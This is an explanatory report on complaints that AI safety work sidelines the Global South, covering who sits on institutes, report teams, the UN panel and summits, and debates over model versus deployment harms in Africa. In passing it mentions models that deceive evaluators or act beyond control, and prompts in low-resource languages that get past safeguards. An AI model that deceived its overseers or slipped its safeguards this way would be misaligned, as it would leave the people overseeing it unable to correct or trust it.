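# The Global South in AI Safety: Criticisms of the Field and the Research Network Founded in Response

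## What do "AI safety" and "Global South" mean, and how did the complaint arise?

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Critics, many of them from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, say that people in a few rich countries have defined the field, funded it and run its tests, and have made little use of the knowledge and experience of people elsewhere. A research network opened in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, partly in response to this complaint.

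### The narrow and the wide sense of AI safety

In its narrow sense, AI safety deals with severe risks from very capable models. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or it might come to operate outside anyone's control. In its broad sense, AI safety covers any serious harm from AI in use, such as when a welfare algorithm wrongly cuts off poor families or a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a language its makers never tested it in.

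In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the wide sense the Safety Conception and the narrow sense the Catastrophic Conception. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They noticed that AI safety researchers often give the wide definition when they describe their field in general terms, but then act as if the narrow one were correct. They argue for the wide sense, partly on practical grounds. The boundary of a field affects which projects get priority, who counts as an expert and whom politicians consult, so a researcher who works on biased lending software could lose priority and influence if that work falls outside "safety".

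Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of AI safety leaves out much of the work on who holds power over AI and whether they hold it legitimately, because such questions are not naturally about reducing harm. A good part of the complaint by critics from the Global South is about these questions, so adopting the wide definition would not settle it.

Official usage is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review that governments requested at a summit in 2023. Its glossary defines a safe system fairly broadly, as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. But the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.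 In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, goes further towards the wide sense. It argues that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering what the system is for, since people will accept different harms in a school than in a hospital. This relates to the distinction between model risk and deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as deceive people or help with a cyberattack. Deployment risk comes from how a system interacts with the institutions, languages and people where it is used. Many real cases involve both. For example, a model's ability to write convincing scam messages is a model risk, but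 the number of people who lose their savings also depends on the local banks and police.

### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task. Definitions vary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, and includes specialised models and systems built on them. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), California's Senate Bill 53 instead sets a threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A numerical threshold is easier to check, but it can go out of date as developers learn to do more with less computation.

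An evaluation is a planned test of how an AI system behaves, before or after release. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), for example, is a widely used benchmark with a large set of multiple-choice questions in English.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. In November 2024, ten institutes and similar offices, including those of Kenya and Singapore, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement describes its members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). A year later the group was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’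 from name* that its coordinator was now Britain's institute, which is now called the AI Security Institute. Some governments have thus stopped using the word "safety" while critics are still arguing with them about what it should cover.

### Which countries belong to the Global South

The Global South means the countries of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia and Oceania. The grouping is based on economic and political position, not latitude. The United Nations trade body, for instance, leaves out Israel, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

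Some authors prefer "Global Majority" or "majority world". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, chose "Global Majority", which refers to the majority of the world's population, because many harms from AI depend more on power than on geography. Marginalised communities in Europe or North America may suffer the same harms as people in Africa or Southeast Asia. Okolo and Raji (2026), an AI researcher and a Nigerian lawyer, use the term for countries in the regions just listed that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation. These definitions do not cover the same places. Singapore, for example, is in one of the listed regions but is hard to describe as marginalised.

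The main objection to the vocabulary is that it groups India, which has its own AI safety institute and has hosted a world summit on AI, with Singapore, a rich city-state, and Malawi, one of the poorest countries in the world. Even sympathetic authors have trouble applying it. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) called India the first Global Majority country to launch an AI safety institute, although Singapore's institute had helped found the international group two months earlier. In the same essay, she included Singapore's 25 AI governance initiatives in her count for Southeast Asia, which she treated as a Global Majority region.

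China is even harder to classify. Okolo treats it mainly as an exporter of AI to Africa, Asia and Latin America. At the United Nations, however, the main bloc of developing countries speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". It did so in talks on AI governance in January 2026, according to a May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

Because "Global South" is a loose term, a count of participants from it can look satisfactory even when they all come from Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates. If the question is who can influence frontier models, it is more useful to distinguish countries that have developers of such models from countries that do not, which puts China and Malawi in different groups.

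### The summits and the United Nations bodies

Much of the international discussion has taken place at a series of summits:

| Date | Place | What came of it or is planned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | The Bletchley Declaration and the mandate for the *International AI Safety Report* |
| May 2024 | Seoul | A statement of intent on cooperation in safety science, from which the institutes' network grew |
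| February 2025 | Paris | The AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | The AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in the Global South |
| June 2027 | Geneva | The next summit |

According to Bengio and colleagues, governments at the Bletchley Park meeting emphasised frontier risks: misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity. The governments' declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the broad sense of safety was included from the start, though with less emphasis. This first meeting was the only one with "safety" in its title.

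By the New Delhi summit, the agenda was much broader. The South Centre's brief lists seven themes in the summit's declaration. "Secure and trusted AI" is one, and the others include access to AI resources, economic growth and skills. Frontier companies and Indian developers were also to join two voluntary commitments, one to study how people really use AI and one to strengthen evaluations across languages and contexts. Many critics had asked for a broader agenda like this, though it arguably left less room for safety in either sense.

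Switzerland will host the next meeting on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, as Swissinfo reported from New Delhi.

The United Nations runs a separate track, whose terms the General Assembly adopted in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly approved the Panel's forty members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, and the members elected Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and other interested parties discuss the Panel's findings and compare policies. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7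 July 2026, with Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs.

### From AI ethics to the Brookings series

The complaint draws on an older argument within AI research. AI ethics researchers were already studying biased algorithms, surveillance and the concentration of wealth and power before the first summit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that AI safety researchers often treated this work as marginal to their field or outside it. Critics from the Global South have a similar grievance, but theirs is also about geography.

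A related line of criticism compares the AI industry with colonial rule. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a researcher of Māori descent, put it most sharply in Brookings' 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*. He described data centres that take water and power from the Pacific as "computational colonialism", and said that technologists treat Indigenous digital spaces as *terra nullius*, the doctrine by which colonisers declared inhabited land to be empty. In his view, the AI safety movement has failed because it chases undefined futures and ignores present damage. His moral argument is forceful, but its conclusion depends on the claim that research on future risks takes money or attention away from present ones, and his opening remarks offered no evidence for that claim.

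Kereopa-Yorke was speaking as a contributor to a series called "AI Safety and the Global Majority". Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had opened the series on 12 February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. She wrote that the dominant discussion of AI safety serves institutions in high-income countries and often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms that marginalised people already suffer. Her definition of AI safety still covers existential threats as well as algorithmic bias. She wanted authors from the Global Majority to question Western assumptions about safety and propose alternatives. Her recommendations included benchmarks built on regional examinations, such as the West African school certificate, and more money for local researchers.

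Six contributors covered Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Oceania and the Caribbean. Okolo named South Asia, Central Asia and the Middle East as areas for later work, so the original series had no essay on India, where the new research network began a year later. Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority* page lists further work through August 2025, including a piece on building capacity in Africa.

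The contributors did not agree on what safety is. At the webinar Craig Ramlal, who wrote on the Caribbean, wanted a definition broad enough to include data sovereignty, economic resilience and the environment. Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America has no clear definition and that Spanish may not have a perfect translation of the term. Grace Chege, of the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, spoke of societal harm from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) largely accepts the frontier risks that Western institutes study, but argues that the institutes would understand those risks better if they knew how scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos operate. The essay shows that one can make the complaint while keeping the narrow sense of safety.

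### Four separate claims

Critics tend to run several claims together, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

One claim is that too few people from the Global South take part in decisions about AI safety. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Singapore chaired a session at Bletchley Park, while Thailand and Vietnam were absent. Anyone with the participant lists can check this kind of claim, though the result depends on who counts as part of the Global South.

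Another complaint, made by Kereopa-Yorke and in milder form by Okolo, is that the field studies the wrong risks. This is partly factual, since one can check what researchers work on and which harms are occurring. But it also involves a judgement about how to weigh a present harm against an uncertain and possibly much larger one, and counting papers will not settle that.

The claim about language is more technical. Tests and safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages, especially low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing models. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that a prompt in a less common language can get past a model's normal safeguards. If so, anyone with a translation tool could exploit the weakness, including people in rich countries. Researchers can test this by giving the same model the same requests in several languages, and someone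 who agrees with the field's priorities could still accept the result.

Finally, critics say that countries of the Global South have too little power to act on what they know. Chege pointed out that frontier companies usually decide alone which parts of a model to release and to whom, which leaves African safety researchers dependent on them. The South Centre says more generally that most countries and stakeholders of the Global South feel the effects of AI but remain "largely unable to influence" how it advances. Even a government that attends every summit and brings sound evidence that a model fails in its languages may have no means of making the developer fix it.

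## How far are Global South countries missing from AI safety work?

Countries can take part in AI safety work by joining a group of testing institutes, nominating an expert, supplying writers for a report, signing a declaration or hosting research. Few do all of these, so how far Global South countries are missing depends on which are counted. It also depends on which countries belong to the Global South. China, Singapore, Türkiye and the Gulf monarchies are hard to place because of their wealth or power, so the strict counts below leave them out and the broad counts include them.

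### The institutes' network

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said at the research network's launch in New Delhi that the Global South had "always been excluded" from the conversation about safety. He thought Kenya was the only Global South country in the network of AI safety institutes. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

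The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists ten members of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Global South has one member in ten, as Thigo says, if Singapore is excluded. The United Nations trade body includes Singapore in the South, and on that broader count there are two members and Thigo is wrong. India has its own safety institute but is not a member. If it joined, the Global South would have two members in eleven, or three with Singapore.

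Counting Kenya as one of ten members also overstates the Global South's share, because one of those members is the European Union, which has 27 member states. France is both an EU state and a separate member, so the ten members represent 35 countries, including Kenya.

The network's first members were nearly the same as the signatories of the May 2024 Seoul summit, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Germany and Italy took part only through the European Union, and Kenya was the one addition. India's institute came too late for the founding, and India was still not listed as a member in July 2026. Knowing whether India asked to join, and what answer it got, would show whether it was excluded or chose not to join.

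Members get to write methods that other people will use. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. Singapore's, Canada's and France's institutes also published papers on open questions in evaluation. Kenya's did not, at least in that round, so membership does not guarantee a large part in the work.

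### Expert bodies: nominating, advising and writing

Several expert bodies publish their membership. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) lists everyone who contributed to it, and *Panel Members* (United Nations) gives the country and workplace of all forty people on the UN's scientific panel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists the steering committee of the body that drew up the priorities.

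| Body, in 2026 | Total | Global South, strict count | Global South, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report: countries that nominated an adviser | 29 | 9 | 14 |
| Safety report: senior advisers, by institution | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Safety report: writing team, by institution | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Singapore Consensus: steering committee, by institution | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| UN scientific panel, by country | 40 | 16 | 21 |

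Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda could each nominate someone to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. They make up 31% of the countries on the strict count, which looks fairly balanced. According to the UK government's July 2025 notice listing the panel's members, seats went to the 30 nations that Britain had invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, plus three international organisations. Those 30 nations included three of Africa's 54 countries. (The thirtieth nation, the United States, had a nominee in 2025 but is missing from the 2026 list.)

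Bengio and colleagues state that these advisers gave "technical feedback only", which the writing team would incorporate "where appropriate". The team, led by the chair, had full discretion over the text. An adviser from Nigeria could therefore point out that a chapter had missed something, but could not add the missing material.

The Global South is almost absent from the group that had this power. Thirty of the 33 writers work at institutions in Europe or North America, two are independent, and one works at Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing. Nobody on the team lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Some of the thirty may come from Global South countries, since affiliations don't show where people were born.

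The report's public author list names Bengio and 91 others and, as Bengio and colleagues present it, includes the national nominees. Balaraman Ravindran of India and Crystal Rugege of Rwanda are both listed as authors. Measuring participation from that list would greatly overstate Global South authorship.

Outside organisations also commented on the draft, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, Digital Umuganda from Rwanda, Qhala from Kenya and Digital Futures Lab, the Indian organisation that later led the New Delhi launch. So the writers consulted people who make the complaint, but as with the national advisers, the writers decided what to do with the comments.

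The Singapore Consensus committee's Global South share depends heavily on how "Global South" is defined. It is 57% on the broad count, the highest of any body in the table, and zero on the strict count. Six of the committee's members work in North America, five in China and three in Singapore. None work in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

The UN panel is the clearest exception to the complaint that Global South countries are missing from AI safety work. Between 40% and just over half of its members come from the Global South, including eight from African countries. The panel issues its own assessments, so these members have authority over the text. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General drew up the list of candidates, and the membership reflects differences in gender, geography and level of technological development.

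Counting by workplace lowers the figure. Of the sixteen members on the strict count, seven hold posts at European or North American universities. Rita Orji of Nigeria, for example, is a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton. That leaves at most nine of the forty who work only in the Global South. Two of the seven could be counted either way. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, and Maria Ressa, a professor at Columbia, co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler. Such members may know both regions well, but where they teach matters if the aim is to build up research in poorer countries.

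The same people also serve on several bodies. Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, sits on the UN panel, was India's nominee to the safety report and belongs to the new Network's scientific council. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil sits on the UN panel and was a senior adviser to the safety report. Northern experts, especially Bengio, also appear repeatedly, but there are fewer Southern names, so a handful of people can account for a large part of a region's presence.

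### Summits: who came, who signed and what they got

Britain invited 30 nations to the first summit, at Bletchley Park, and nine to fourteen of them were in the Global South. The claim that the Global South has "always been excluded" is therefore too strong for that summit, although most of the countries left out were in the Global South.

The number of signatories fell at the second summit and then grew quickly. Hindustan Times' *70 countries sign New Delhi AI declaration, more expected* lists 30 for Bletchley Park, 11 for Seoul and 58 for Paris. These figures are rough, and Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's digital office, who spoke after Thigo in New Delhi, gave "around 30" for Seoul. The counts probably differ because leaders and ministers endorsed separate texts there.

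Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had joined the New Delhi Declaration by the close of the summit. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, which brought the total to 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). About 118 countries attended the summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026).

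It is harder to say how many of the New Delhi endorsers were in the Global South. Millennium Post names 44 of the 86 countries, and 14 to 18 of those are in the Global South, depending on whether China, Singapore, Oman and the United Arab Emirates are counted. But the newspaper's selection is not a representative sample, and it leaves out India, the host. Calculating the Global South's share of endorsers would require the full list.

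What a signature was worth varied even more than the numbers did:

- An invitation to Bletchley Park brought a seat on the safety report's advisory panel, which the country still had more than two years later.
- The eleven Seoul signatories became, with small changes, the institutes' network.
- Paris produced a long list of names without two of the most important ones, since the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.
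- New Delhi got both of them, and China too, but for a text that Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls nonbinding.

The New Delhi declaration came with several joint projects, including the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice. All are voluntary, as The New Indian Express' *88 nations endorse AI Impact Summit declaration in New Delhi* (2026) reported. A country that wants to test models in its own hospitals might find the Commons useful, but the country gets no vote over anything and no claim on any developer. The smallest group of signatories got the most durable institution, and signing brought much less once almost every country could do it.

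The UN Global Dialogue is open to all 193 member states, so no country is formally missing, but attending does not guarantee influence over the discussion. Santosh Sidgel, who runs a digital rights organisation in Nepal, went to the July 2026 meeting in Geneva and described it in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (Sidgel, 2026). He saw "significant participation from the Global Majority" and thought the meeting useful. Yet he found that the realities of developing countries got less attention than the opportunities of AI, and that Indigenous communities and people with disabilities hardly came up. This is one person's impression, though he has no obvious reason to play down the meeting.

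### Research, money and computing power

Membership lists are easy to count because they are public, but they don't measure where safety papers, fellowships, grants and computing power are. Critics often mean these when they say that a few rich countries run the field. The safety report's writing team of 33 is weak evidence of where the research is done. Its members were presumably chosen for their published work, but the selection can also reflect whom the organisers knew.

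A good count of papers would need a definition of AI safety and a rule for whether an author belongs to a country by origin or by workplace. The broad definition includes work on bias, health and labour, which people do in many more countries than research on loss of control, so the choice of definition could change the result a great deal. On the UN panel, the choice between origin and workplace is enough to change the count from sixteen people to nine.

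Grants are similarly hard to assign to a country. A foundation might pay an organisation in London that then hires researchers in Nairobi, and the grant would count as British or Kenyan depending on whether one recorded the organisation's location or the researchers'. Nearly all safety funding may well stay in the United States and Britain, but panel membership is not enough to show that.

National totals are most misleading for computing power. Hindustan Times reported that India had about 58,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run large models, and wanted 100,000 by the end of 2026. That is a lot of hardware for a country whose researchers are said to be short of it, but the figure doesn't measure how many hours on those chips a safety researcher can get, or at what price. It also doesn't cover other Global South countries, such as Malawi.

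### Why are they missing?

In New Delhi, Thigo named four gaps but gave no data for any of them. Researchers in the Global South lack access to computing power and the capacity for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Models and tests fit their languages and cultures badly. A handful of institutions control the benchmarks, and therefore which harms get measured.

The first two could explain why people are absent. The language mismatch is mainly a complaint about the quality of the tests, though it could also keep out researchers who are not comfortable working in English. Control of the benchmarks is more a description of unequal power than a cause of it.

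There is some direct evidence that money can decide who takes part. Sidgel could attend the Geneva meeting because a project set up to widen participation in AI governance paid for or otherwise supported his trip. Without that help, a Nepali organisation with a stake in the outcome might not have attended. This is a single case, so it does not show how often money is the deciding factor.

A lack of staff is a related explanation. Danish (2026), a programme officer at the South Centre, argues in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that too many forums with overlapping agendas have pushed developing countries' priorities to the margins. This is plausible, since a ministry with two or three AI specialists would have had to follow four summits, the institutes' network, the UN panel and the Global Dialogue between 2023 and 2026. Danish asks the panel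 to map who takes part in which forum, which would be a way to test his argument.

Thigo also pointed out that his colleagues have to evaluate models without the access that a developer's own staff have. Most independent researchers in Europe and North America share this handicap, so it explains a gap between North and South only if companies give more access to testers in rich countries. A list of which outside groups have received early or deep access, and where they work, would show whether companies do this.

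The effects of hiring networks and visas are harder still to assess. Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, told the New Delhi audience that the people who build safety work are not the people exposed to the problems. The safety report's writing team fits that description, but it might also fit if the organisers had simply picked the most published specialists they could find. We would need to know who applied or was considered but not chosen to tell these explanations apart. Visa barriers are hard to measure for a similar reason, since attendance lists omit everyone who was refused a visa.

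The explanation with the best evidence is that whoever drew up the first list largely fixed who would take part later. Britain's 2023 invitations determined who could nominate an adviser in 2026, and the Seoul signatures largely determined who joined the institutes' network. The UN instead had a rule that its panel should reflect the world's geography, and it filled 16 to 21 of its 40 places from the Global South. The safety report's writing team, working at about the same time, had at most one member from the Global South out of 33. The Global South's shortages of money, chips and training were the same for both bodies, so they cannot explain the whole difference. Part of it may come from the UN panel's broader subject, which includes opportunities and development as well as risks and so gives it more people to choose from. Even so, organisers can change a selection rule in a year, much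 faster than anyone can fix a shortage of trained researchers.

### Is it just that frontier models are built elsewhere?

A sceptic could accept every number above and still reject the word "exclusion", on the grounds that nobody has shut anyone out. Frontier models come from a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, and the people who understand those models best tend to work near the companies or at universities with close ties to them. On this view, a technical report about frontier models has few writers in Africa because the companies are mostly elsewhere, which is also why Africa has few frontier engineers.

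Whether a country builds frontier models poorly explains its place in the official bodies. If membership depended on building them, China would be in the institutes' network, and Australia, Kenya and Singapore would not. Many of the 29 countries that nominated an adviser to the safety report also have no frontier developer. Governments clearly gave out these seats on other grounds, such as alliances, regional balance and attendance at an earlier meeting.

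That explanation is more plausible for the writing team, whose job required detailed knowledge of current models. But none of the 33 writers lists a frontier company as an employer. They work at universities, think tanks and small research organisations. Much of their task was to read and summarise published research, which someone in São Paulo or Bengaluru can also do. Perhaps few people in Africa, Latin America and South Asia had the right specialism in 2025. That would reasonably explain a small share of writers from these regions, but it is a less convincing explanation for having none, since qualified senior advisers from universities in Brazil and Chile worked on the same report.

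Another question is who should have a say. Thigo argued that countries of the global majority bear the brunt of AI's effects. Usage figures do not obviously support him. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But people can also lose out because of an AI system they never use, such as one run by a bank or a ministry. Whether the harms are in fact worse in global majority countries is part of the dispute over the field's priorities.

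Thigo's own remarks partly support the objection. He said that in artificial intelligence the Global North is "two countries and a few companies", and he wanted the Network to reach out to colleagues in Western Europe as well. If he is right, part of what critics describe as a Global South problem affects every country without a frontier developer, including rich ones.

Ee and Kraprayoon noticed that Thailand and Vietnam were absent from the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Neither country is on the UK government's list of the 30 nations it invited, so their absence doesn't show that their governments were uninterested.

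## Does the field study the wrong risks?

More seats for the Global South would achieve little if its representatives had to work on problems that hardly affect their countries. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that international safety work increasingly measures one kind of risk and overlooks many harms that people in Africa already suffer. Liz Orembo works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She wrote three weeks after the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she says the safety session dealt with making national frameworks compatible and did not try to define safety.

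### Orembo's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. International safety bodies mostly measure model risk. The safety institutes test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks, deceive its evaluators or act autonomously in unsafe ways.
2. Many of the harms that Africans experience are deployment risks, such as discrimination, exclusion, surveillance and automated decisions that nobody can challenge.
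3. Because these harms depend on a system's surroundings, they can appear when it moves to another country, even if its makers change nothing.
4. Safeguards depend on their surroundings too. A transparency report is useful where a court, a regulator or a newspaper can act on it, and much less useful elsewhere.
5. A model can therefore pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm.

Several of these claims are empirical. Readers can check the claim about what the safety institutes test against the institutes' publications, and the first joint guidance from their network fits Orembo's description. Checking how many of Africa's AI harms come from deployment is harder because it requires a count of harms. To test whether safeguards fail where institutions are weak, researchers could compare how the same disclosure rule works in a country with strong institutions and one with weak institutions,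 but Orembo cites no such comparison.

Orembo's conclusion needs little evidence, since it only says that a model *can* pass the tests and still do harm. The field's priorities should depend on how often this happens and how badly people are hurt. Orembo also calls deployment harms "existential" because of their "slow violence", which is a moral judgement that counting the harms could not settle.

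The argument also mixes two problems: inadequate evaluations of frontier models, and systems that nobody has tested at all. A credit-scoring program may be a simple statistical formula that no safety institute would test as a frontier model. If so, better frontier evaluations wouldn't help. Medical translation supports her argument better, because general-purpose models do it. She reports that the UN's scientific panel found cases where machines had translated antibiotics as insecticides.

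Yannis Ioannidis, president of the computing association ACM, separates the safety of AI from the safety of its use. According to Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), he said in New Delhi that the technology itself raises no social issue. If he is right, a model tester in London can't be responsible for how a ministry in another country handles appeals. Orembo could accept much of this, since she proposes a regional institute under the African Union to produce evidence from African settings, rather than asking the existing institutes to do all the work.

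### Harms from systems in use

Orembo's examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, digital identity that citizens can't meaningfully refuse, and automated welfare with no way to appeal. She doesn't name a country or supplier for any of them.

In the credit example, a scoring system trained on bank records would have little data on a street trader who is paid in cash, so it would give her a low score or none. The lender would refuse her a loan, so she would never build up a repayment history, and her next score would be no better. The system might be quite accurate for people with bank accounts, and a test that included only those people would miss the problem.

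There are real cases of the other two. In October 2021 Kenya's High Court ruled the roll-out of a national digital identity card unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to personal data. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that a program linking records from different government departments in the Indian state of Telangana had wrongly marked a poor family as car owners, and the family lost its subsidised food. The Telangana case fits Orembo's argument closely, because the same kind of matching error in a marketing database would only be a nuisance. The Kenyan case fits less well, since an identity card need not involve AI.

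*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives further African cases. Speakers gave more at a New Delhi roundtable co-hosted by the ILINA Program and AI Safety South Africa, where Okolo spoke about automatic exam grading. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

| Place | System | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Police facial recognition cameras | Police said the cameras helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects; activists objected |
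| Bulawayo, Zimbabwe | Facial recognition cameras | Activists feared surveillance |
| Kenya, 2022 election | Altered audio clips and social media bots | False stories spread and worsened ethnic tensions |
| Ghana, presidential election | ChatGPT, used to write comments and articles | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| Nigeria and South Africa | Automatic exam grading | Students had trouble disputing their scores |

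The Ugandan case is the best support for Orembo's argument. Segun and colleagues cite a news report that the police were using the cameras to crack down on dissent after anti-government protests. If so, a more accurate system would have been worse for the protesters, yet it would have scored higher on a test of accuracy.

The other cases are weaker. In Bulawayo the activists described only what might happen. The Kenyan claim about ethnic tension rests on a BBC article whose headline is about misinformation over academic qualifications. In Ghana we don't know whether the comments changed any votes, and a frontier company found and closed the accounts. Okolo mentioned the exam cases briefly and did not name the universities.

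She also explained why the evidence is so thin. When she searches AI incident databases for "Africa", she gets results about African Americans, and she mostly hears of African cases through social media. A low count in these databases is therefore poor evidence of how much goes wrong in Africa.

At the Network's launch, Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, described a farming tool that gives women planting advice in a male-sounding voice. She said such a tool could worsen violence against women where it is already common and nobody consulted the community. Perhaps a jealous partner would object to the voice, though she didn't spell this out. The farming tool is an illustration, and according to Digital Watch's transcript, Chair said the real case occurred when people were deploying internet services for a community. That case shows that a design detail can cause harm,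 but it isn't a documented harm from AI.

Some people are harmed before anyone uses the finished system. Content moderators look at violent or sexual posts to decide whether they should stay online, and data workers label similar material so that a model can learn to recognise it. Chair mentioned underpaid content moderators in Kenya, where moderators have taken Meta, Facebook's owner, to court over their treatment. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of abuse for OpenAI took home less than two dollars an hour. Their labelling was safety work, meant to make ChatGPT less toxic. These harms come from how companies make and maintain AI, so they fit neither model risk nor deployment risk as Orembo uses the terms.

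### How wide should safety be?

Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, has a definition of AI safety that would cover them. According to the transcript, he said at the launch that Kenya looks at AI "from minds to models". He probably said "mines to models", since he then talked about water, the environment and the "footprints" of a model. On this view, safety begins with the minerals in the hardware and includes bias and disinformation, and somebody should be accountable at every stage.

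Segun and colleagues also want a broad field. Their definition includes security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks, but it refers to the harms of frontier AI models. One of their cases, police cameras in Uganda, is not obviously frontier AI, so their cases are broader than their definition. Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's AI strategy, defines safety as "the protection of people, not only systems". He wants lawyers, social scientists, teachers and affected communities to help write the policy.

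The contributors to the 2025 Brookings series disagree substantively about what AI safety covers. Ramlal (2025) gives the broadest definition in *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies*. He counts economic resilience as part of safety, noting that the Caribbean depends on tourism and on call centres, where chatbots could replace staff. He would also make reversing "brain drain", the emigration of skilled people, a core component.

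Maia Levy Daniel found that safety is understood in more legal terms in Latin America. At the Brookings webinar, she said that safety there usually means requirements for AI systems and duties for the people responsible for them, to limit harm and protect human rights. The region's bills mostly deal with bias, transparency, privacy and human oversight, but few specify what a company must do. One exception she gave was a Brazilian bill, passed by the Senate after three years of discussion, which sets out a detailed method for assessing an algorithm's impact.

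Jam Kraprayoon, who studies AI and national security, saw no shared definition of AI safety in Southeast Asia. Policymakers there often connect safety with older concerns, such as harmful material involving children. But he thought their main worry was missing out on the AI boom, which is hardly a safety concern.

Ben Kereopa-Yorke put resource use first for Oceania, saying that AI facilities drain up to 6% of district water supplies. In *AI infrastructure's environmental costs clash with Pacific Island nations' needs* (2025), he recommends Indigenous approaches such as the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, as a better basis for governing technology. Grace Chege of ILINA focuses on frontier systems, which is closest to the field's usual sense of AI safety.

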